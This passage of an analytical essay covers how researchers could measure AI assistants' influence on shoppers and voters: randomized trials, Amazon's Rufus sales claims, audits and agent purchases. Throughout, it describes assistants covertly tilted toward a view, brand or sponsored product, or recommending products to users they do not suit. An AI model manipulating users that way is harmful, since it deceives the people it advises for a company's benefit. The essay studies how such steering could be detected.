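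In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly biased in favor of social media for some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work fairly well when the conversation is already about the subject being promoted. Shoppers who ask which headphones to buy have raised the subject themselves, so the bookshop experiment is probably the better guide to shopping advice. The political trial is more relevant to an assistant that promotes a brand while helping someone plan a trip.

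Even the restrained version could hurt a company that used it. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't use it significantly less during the eight weeks, so a company that tracked only usage might not have noticed the problem by then.

### What happens after the trial

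A randomized trial identifies the average effect of a particular kind of advice on the people who took part, and the researcher doesn't need to know their priors or λ, or assume that they update by Bayes' rule. Random assignment also prevents bias from differences between people who choose to use an assistant and those who don't. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that the shopping assistant of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, was most popular with people who already had an established relationship with the platform. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the assistant's influence with the effects of that relationship. Users also switched between chat and ordinary search, so a trial that randomizes access may change how people search as well as what advice they get.

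A trial can give a misleading picture of what would happen if a company gave everyone tilted advice for years. Suppose again that headphones suit 30 users in 100, that people buy only if they are at least 50 percent sure the headphones suit them, and that they can't do their own research. They have learned from experience that the assistant recommends the headphones only to people they suit. The company now secretly recommends them to everyone in a small trial. All of these users trust the recommendation and buy, so the trial shows the share of users who buy rising from 30 to 100 percent. If the company did the same for all its users, they would eventually learn that the recommendation meant nothing. They would then be only 30 percent sure that the headphones suited them, so nobody would buy.

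The trial correctly measured the effect of tilted advice on people who still expected honest advice. Liao's model describes the other extreme, where everyone already knows the strategy. Eight weeks of the political trial or five months of the sales trial may fall in between, depending on how quickly users find out that a recommendation was bad. Users could take much longer to find this out about headphones that hurt after a month than about a movie.

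Market-wide effects can also differ from those in a trial, because customers compete with each other and so do companies. Suppose a hotel has 10 rooms and would fill them all without an assistant. In a trial with two equal groups, the visitors with an assistant book 6 rooms and the others book the remaining 4. The assistant seems to have raised bookings by 50 percent, but giving it to everyone would still fill only 10 rooms. Tannenbaum planned to check for this by repeating the analysis without the dates on which hotels sold out. Similarly, a chatbot might win customers for one retailer from another, then lose that advantage once both retailers have chatbots. Fang and colleagues note that the long-run effect on sales depends on such competition.

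The researchers also wrote the assistant's instructions in the bookshop and the political trial. Their results show how much current models can influence people when told to, but companies may give their own assistants different instructions. Outsiders can't randomize those instructions without the company's help, though they can test what a deployed assistant recommends.

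## Observation of deployed AI assistants

Most public data on deployed assistants come from website traffic, company announcements and surveys. These sources now include a lot of data on shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

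### Clicks, budgets and checkouts

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts a visit to a US retail site as AI traffic if the shopper clicked a link in an AI service. On Cyber Monday 2026, these visits were up 91 percent from a year earlier and ended in a purchase 72 percent more often than other visits. The year before, the difference was 17 percent. Sugue's *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (2026) reports that Adobe put it at 90 percent for September 2026.

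This advantage can grow without the advice becoming more persuasive. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about headphones and 10 of them buy a pair. If all 100 click through to a shop, 10 percent of the visits end in a purchase. If the assistant starts comparing products inside the chat and only the 50 most interested people click, the same 10 sales make up 20 percent of visits. This filtering probably isn't the whole explanation, because Adobe also found that visitors from AI assistants spent 94 percent more time on the sites than other visitors, which we wouldn't expect of people who had finished comparing.

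Click data also miss anyone who reads a recommendation in a chatbot and then goes to the shop directly. Adobe would count that visit as non-AI traffic even if the person made the purchase because of the recommendation.

Surveys show that people who shop with AI differ from those who don't. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46 percent more than average. An analyst who compared their spending with other people's would mistake spending they had already planned for the assistant's influence.

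The most useful records would come from purchases inside a chatbot, because the same company could then see both the advice and the order, while outsiders mostly see the totals that companies choose to announce. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, was the first platform to let people buy its products directly in ChatGPT. They also cite a figure that more than 20 percent of Etsy's referral traffic (visits through links on other sites) comes from ChatGPT. Linked records of advice and purchases are close to what Jun and Lee's narrower bounds require, though an analyst would also need data on people without access to the assistant.

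### What Amazon's 60 percent means

Amazon makes the best-known claim of this kind about Rufus, the AI assistant in its store. It says customers who use Rufus while shopping are over 60 percent more likely to buy something on that trip. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon expected Rufus to bring in more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales it would not otherwise have made. Modern Retail (2026) later gave figures of nearly $12 billion and 300 million users for 2025.

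An assistant with no influence could still produce the 60 percent figure. Suppose that customers need something specific on 300 of every 1,000 shopping trips and buy on 40 percent of those trips. On the other 700, they are browsing and buy on 10 percent. Rufus doesn't change these rates, but customers use it on 90 of the trips with a specific need and only 60 of the browsing trips.

| Kind of trip | Trips with Rufus | Purchases | Trips without Rufus | Purchases |
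|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs something specific | 90 | 36 | 210 | 84 |
| Browsing | 60 | 6 | 640 | 64 |
| All trips | 150 | 42 (28%) | 850 | 148 (17%) |

Customers who use Rufus are 61 percent more likely to buy, but the total number of purchases would be 190 with or without it. Rufus users buy more often because 60 percent of shopping trips with Rufus start from a specific need, compared with 25 percent of trips without it.

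The same figure could even occur if Rufus reduced sales. Suppose customers used Rufus on 120 of the trips with a specific need and 30 of the browsing trips, and it talked some of them out of buying on the first kind of trip, so that only 30 percent of those 120 trips ended in a purchase. Amazon would have lost 12 sales because of Rufus, but Rufus users would still be 59 percent more likely to buy than everyone else.

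Amazon could compare customers with similar purchase histories, but a purchase history doesn't show why someone opened the app today. A customer may also ask Rufus a question after deciding what to buy. Amazon places the assistant on product pages, so someone who has already chosen a pair of headphones can ask whether they come with a case and then buy them.

The analytics company Sensor Tower found an even larger gap, with Rufus users 2.74 times as likely to buy. It interpreted the gap as a sign that these users already intended to buy. It also found that heavy users temporarily abandoned Rufus during Amazon's Big Spring Sale. People buy more during a sale anyway, so a drop in use then would make Rufus's influence look smaller in a comparison over time, whereas users' prior intent would make it look larger.

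Calling the sales "incremental" doesn't establish that Rufus caused them. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $ 10 billion in sales* (2025) reports that the sales figure takes into account a rolling seven-day attribution window. Under such a window, a company typically credits a tool with purchases that customers make within seven days of using it. In the table, crediting Rufus with all its users' purchases would give 42 sales. Subtracting what they would have bought at the non-users' rate would still leave 16, although the true number is zero.

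*Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem with older recommendation systems. It cites an estimate that recommendations account for 35 percent of the pages people visit on Amazon, and points out that people would have visited some of those pages anyway. An analyst has to say what the recommendation is being compared with, such as no mention of the product, a list in order of popularity or a human editor's choice, because only some of these comparisons measure steering.

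Amazon could measure the total effect by withholding Rufus from a random group of customers and comparing their purchases with those of all other customers, including those who don't use Rufus. The difference might be small. With the figures in the table, a 10 percent increase in Rufus users' purchases would raise total purchases by about 2 percent, but a company with 300 million users could detect a change of that size.

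### Finding a market without the assistant

Without such an experiment, Liao's method needs some markets that the assistant doesn't reach. Few places permanently lack an assistant, so an analyst would have to look for temporary or partial gaps in access.

A staggered launch gives some customers an assistant before others. According to PPC Land, Amazon began testing its shopping assistant Rufus in February 2024 and opened it to all US customers that July, ahead of Prime Day. Comparing sales before and after July would mix the assistant's effect with Prime Day's. Comparing customers with and without early access would isolate the assistant's effect only if Amazon chose the early group at random. In that case, Jun and Lee's approach would need fewer assumptions than Liao's to estimate the persuasion rate among users.

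An outage is closer to a chance event, since it doesn't depend on what customers want to buy. But someone who can't reach an assistant for three hours may use a rival or just wait. People also buy today on advice they got last week. An outage therefore measures the effect of a short delay in getting advice, and that effect could be close to zero even if the advice itself has a large effect.

Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers' output. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their study as finding that highly productive programmers did worse work when they had AI assistance. A ban can therefore reveal an assistant's effect on behavior, but this study measured work rather than purchases or beliefs.

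An analyst applying Liao's method to a ban would face two further problems. First, all the towns in the country lose the assistant at once, so the analyst could confuse the ban's effects with those of other national events in the same weeks. Second, people keep the beliefs they formed while they had access. Suppose an assistant has convinced people that 40 percent of headphone batches are good, when the true figure is 30 percent. Sales during the ban would reflect the 40 percent belief, and the analyst would mistake it for what people believed before any advice.

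Changes in where an app displays its assistant could serve as an instrument for assistant use, as channel numbers did for Fox News viewing in Martin and Yurukoglu's study. If a company moved the chat button from a menu to the home page, more people would use the assistant, but the value of the products would stay the same. The change would have to reach some regions or customers earlier than others for reasons unrelated to demand. This method would estimate the effect on people who use an assistant only when it is easy to find, which may differ from the effect on regular users.

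Access to an AI assistant is also a poor measure of its use. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants in a forecasting experiment could get advice from an assistant. When getting advice took an extra step, some didn't try, and others tried but failed to get a recommendation.

Some research designs can estimate a recommender's influence without data from a market that lacks one. Calvano and colleagues describe a study in which Aguiar and Waldfogel compared songs that made it onto popular Spotify playlists with songs that barely missed, and found that inclusion significantly affected how much people listened to a song. A company that scores products to decide which ones its assistant mentions could likewise compare products just above and just below the cutoff. The result would apply only to products near the cutoff, as the playlist study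 applies only to songs that were already good candidates.

Outside researchers can also change what consenting users see. Farronato and colleagues recruited Amazon customers to install a browser extension that recorded their search results and purchases. In a later experiment, they replaced some of the results with products from further down the list. Researchers could measure steering without the company's help by using an extension to edit a chatbot's answers, for instance by removing a sponsored product. But this would affect only recruited volunteers, and the company could still change parts of the conversation that the extension doesn't edit.

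### Fifty upgrades and millions of sellers

In the second step, Liao looks for one strategy that explains all the markets with the persuader. However, PPC Land reports that Amazon made more than 50 technical upgrades to Rufus in 2025 and gave it memory and the ability to buy automatically. Each upgrade could change what Rufus recommends, and memory lets it give two customers different answers to the same question.

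Suppose the assistant in the earlier example is honest for half the year and follows the prosecutor's rule for the other half, and users know when it changes. The students' average share is 30 percent in both halves. The commuters' share is 30 percent in the first half and 56 percent in the second, for an average of 43 percent. An analyst who assumes one strategy all year and fits the commuters' share would infer that the assistant recommends the headphones in all 30 good towns and 13 bad ones. But that strategy would give a share of 36 percent among students, and the observed share is 30. The analyst could tell from the mismatch that something was wrong with the model, but not that the assistant had changed strategy halfway through the year.

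Sellers may change too. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million Etsy listings, about a million of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, and trained a smaller model to predict this decision, once with the text of the listing and once without it. The improvement in the predictions, in bits, measures how much information about the decision a model can get from the text. It rose from about zero before ChatGPT's release to 0.143 bits afterwards, out of a possible 1.

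The improvement was larger for everyday goods and absent for categories such as art, where buyers may dislike signs of AI. It remained after Frey and Ethayarajh controlled for listings that sellers had written with AI. These results fit with sellers adapting to assistants, either deliberately or by copying successful listings, but they don't show that the new listings sold better. GPT-5-mini is also newer than most of the listings, so its choices may differ from those of the assistants shoppers used when the listings appeared.

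Buyers also read these listings, which complicates the analysis of market shares. If a seller adds "high customer satisfaction" to a page to attract assistants, the phrase could also change the beliefs of people who never use one. Sales of that product would then be a poor guide to what people would buy if assistants didn't exist, even in a region where nobody used them.

Other advisers can adapt as well. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser who expects clients to consult an AI shifts their own recommendation in the opposite direction. Suppose a salesperson wants a customer to rate a pair of headphones at 10, the AI says 6, and the customer averages the two. The salesperson can say 14, and the customer ends up at 10, just as if there were no AI and the salesperson had said 10. An analyst would see no change in sales and conclude that the AI had no influence, even though the salesperson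 had offset its influence. Customers who didn't consult the AI would end up at 14, so the AI could affect even people who never use it.

Signals are also unlikely to be independent across towns, because many users share one model. If the signals in any two of n towns have a correlation of ρ, the average over those towns is only as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent towns. With 1,000 towns and a correlation of just 0.1, this is about 10. An analyst could get more separate draws by studying many products instead of many towns, as long as the assistant treated all the products by the same rule. A general tendency to favor famous brands would make those draws correlated too.

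### Asking the assistant what it recommends

An analyst of AI advice has one large advantage over Liao, because they can put shoppers' questions to the assistant and record its answers. Liu and Sinchaisri point out that other people can often predict or reproduce a widely available AI's advice by querying the same tool, but without knowing whether a given person consulted it.

Suppose a testing laboratory has examined 100 headphone models and found that 30 are good. An auditor writes a set of typical requests, submits each one many times, and counts how often the assistant recommends each model. The result is an estimate of

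Pr( recommendation | quality of the product, request ),

which is the persuasion strategy itself. An audit can therefore tell an honest assistant from one that follows the prosecutor's rule, which the students' average share could not do.

An audit can also look for steering by comparing sponsored products with unsponsored ones of the same quality, or the same product before and after its maker signs an advertising deal. If the assistant recommends a mediocre pair of headphones in 10 percent of answers before the deal and 40 percent afterwards, the deal probably influenced the advice. This comparison doesn't depend on any theory of how people learn. A model update in the same week could also explain the change, so the auditor would want to check whether recommendations of similar products without a deal changed too.

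However, auditors don't ask the same questions as users. A real user may have told the assistant about a sore ear or a small budget months ago, and may ask five follow-up questions before deciding. The bookshop experiment suggests that much of the persuasion comes from how an assistant describes the alternatives, which a count of recommendations would miss. Company logs would contain the actual conversations, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing a system is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Users could donate their own conversations instead, but those who agreed might not be typical.

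An audit also can't show what users believe about the assistant, but once it has identified the assistant's strategy, an analyst can use market shares to estimate how many users understand that strategy. Suppose an audit finds that the assistant follows the prosecutor's rule. Students who know this buy the headphones 30 percent of the time, and students who think the assistant is honest buy them 60 percent of the time. If the actual share is 45 percent, half of the students must wrongly think the assistant is honest. If the assistant became honest and everyone knew it, the share would be 30 percent, so steering accounts for 15 points of the actual share.

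This calculation still requires the students' prior and their cost of information, which Liao would get from markets without the assistant. It also assumes that every student consults the assistant. A survey of users could supply some of these numbers, and asking them how often they think the assistant recommends bad products would check the estimate of trust directly.

### Tennis umpires under review

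Almog and colleagues estimated a rational inattention model of tennis umpires' decisions before and after the introduction of AI review. In 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge an umpire's call. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras and software with an average error of 3.6 millimeters, then determined whether the ball had landed in or out. The system had already recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before challenges began, so the researchers could check umpires' calls in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

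For balls that landed within 20 millimeters of the line, umpires called 43 percent in before review was introduced and 49 percent afterwards, although the fraction that were actually in hardly changed. The rules give umpires a reason to call close balls in. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, often with an angry player and a crowd watching.

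The model works much like the headphone example. Let h be the fraction of balls called in that really were in, and l the fraction of balls called out that were in. For an umpire who pays the optimal amount of attention,

h / l = exp( loss from a wrong "out" call / cost of attention ).

Before review, for balls within 100 millimeters of the line, h was 0.892 and l was 0.172. The ratio is 5.18, and its logarithm is 1.64. If we set the loss from a wrong "out" call to 1, the cost of attention is 1 / 1.64, or 0.61. With review, h was 0.883 and l was 0.134, which gives a ratio of 6.60 and a logarithm of 1.89. If the cost of attention did not change, the loss must have risen to 0.61 × 1.89, or 1.15, which means umpires acted as if wrong "out" calls had become 15 percent worse.

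Almog and colleagues estimate that players challenged about 45 percent of these errors. If the whole increase comes from the challenged errors, each of those must be about 33 percent worse than before. In a 2025 version of the study, they put this figure at 37 percent. They seem to have used the fraction of in balls that umpires called in, whereas the model requires the fraction of balls called in that were actually in, but the two results are close.

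Like Liao's method, the estimate uses a period without the AI to determine the cost of attention and a period with it to determine what the AI changed. It is more convincing than the Fox News estimate because Hawk-Eye recorded whether each ball was in or out. Without this record, an analyst who saw "in" calls rise from 43 to 49 percent couldn't have ruled out that players were hitting more balls in.

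Even in this favorable case, the evidence has limits. The change took more than a year to appear in full, so a study of the first few months would have understated it. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. Hawk-Eye also gives umpires no advice before they decide. It changes the consequences of a mistake, whereas a shopping assistant mainly changes what people know. The study shows that researchers can estimate this kind of model from field data, but it doesn't test the part about persuasion.

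### When the assistant does the buying

Some assistants now make purchases themselves. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts orders that AI agents complete for shoppers, from finding the product to paying for it, at online shops that use Forter's services. Around Black Friday 2026, there were 197 times as many of these orders as in the previous year's peak season, and they averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. The growth started from a tiny base, however. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, equivalent to about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in total payments it processed over the same days a year earlier.

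If a user asks an agent to buy "good headphones under $100" and doesn't look at the options, the user has no belief about the product for the agent to change. A product's share of these purchases then depends only on what users ask for and how the agent chooses, not on users' priors or costs of information.

Steering is much easier to measure in AI agents than in people, because a researcher can give the same request to a tilted agent and a neutral one and see both choices. Nobody can observe both choices for a single person. Suppose that, of 100 requests, the neutral agent buys the promoted brand for 12 and the tilted agent for 20. Under the monotonicity assumption that the tilt never prevents a purchase of that brand, the persuasion rate is 8 / 88, or 9 percent. When each agent always makes the same choice for a given request, the researcher can compare them request by request and doesn't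 need this assumption. If the tilt added 10 purchases and prevented 2, for example, the rate would be 10 / 88, or 11 percent. When the choices vary from run to run, the researcher can still estimate the difference between the agents' average purchase rates by repeating each request.

Outsiders would still need access to a neutral version of the agent, and the total effect would still depend on what users would have bought on their own. The agent's owner may also care more about whether the agent makes a purchase than about which product it chooses. Meta, for example, hopes to cover the cost of its free shopping agent, Muse, with fees on the purchases it completes, according to Landymore. A test that compared only brands would miss purchases made when the user would have been better off waiting.

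The user's beliefs still affect the decision to hand over the purchase. Wahba reports that only 23 percent of adults trust generative AI to handle their transactions. Those who do are unlikely to be a random sample, so comparing their purchases with everyone else's would have the same self-selection problem as Amazon's figure for Rufus.
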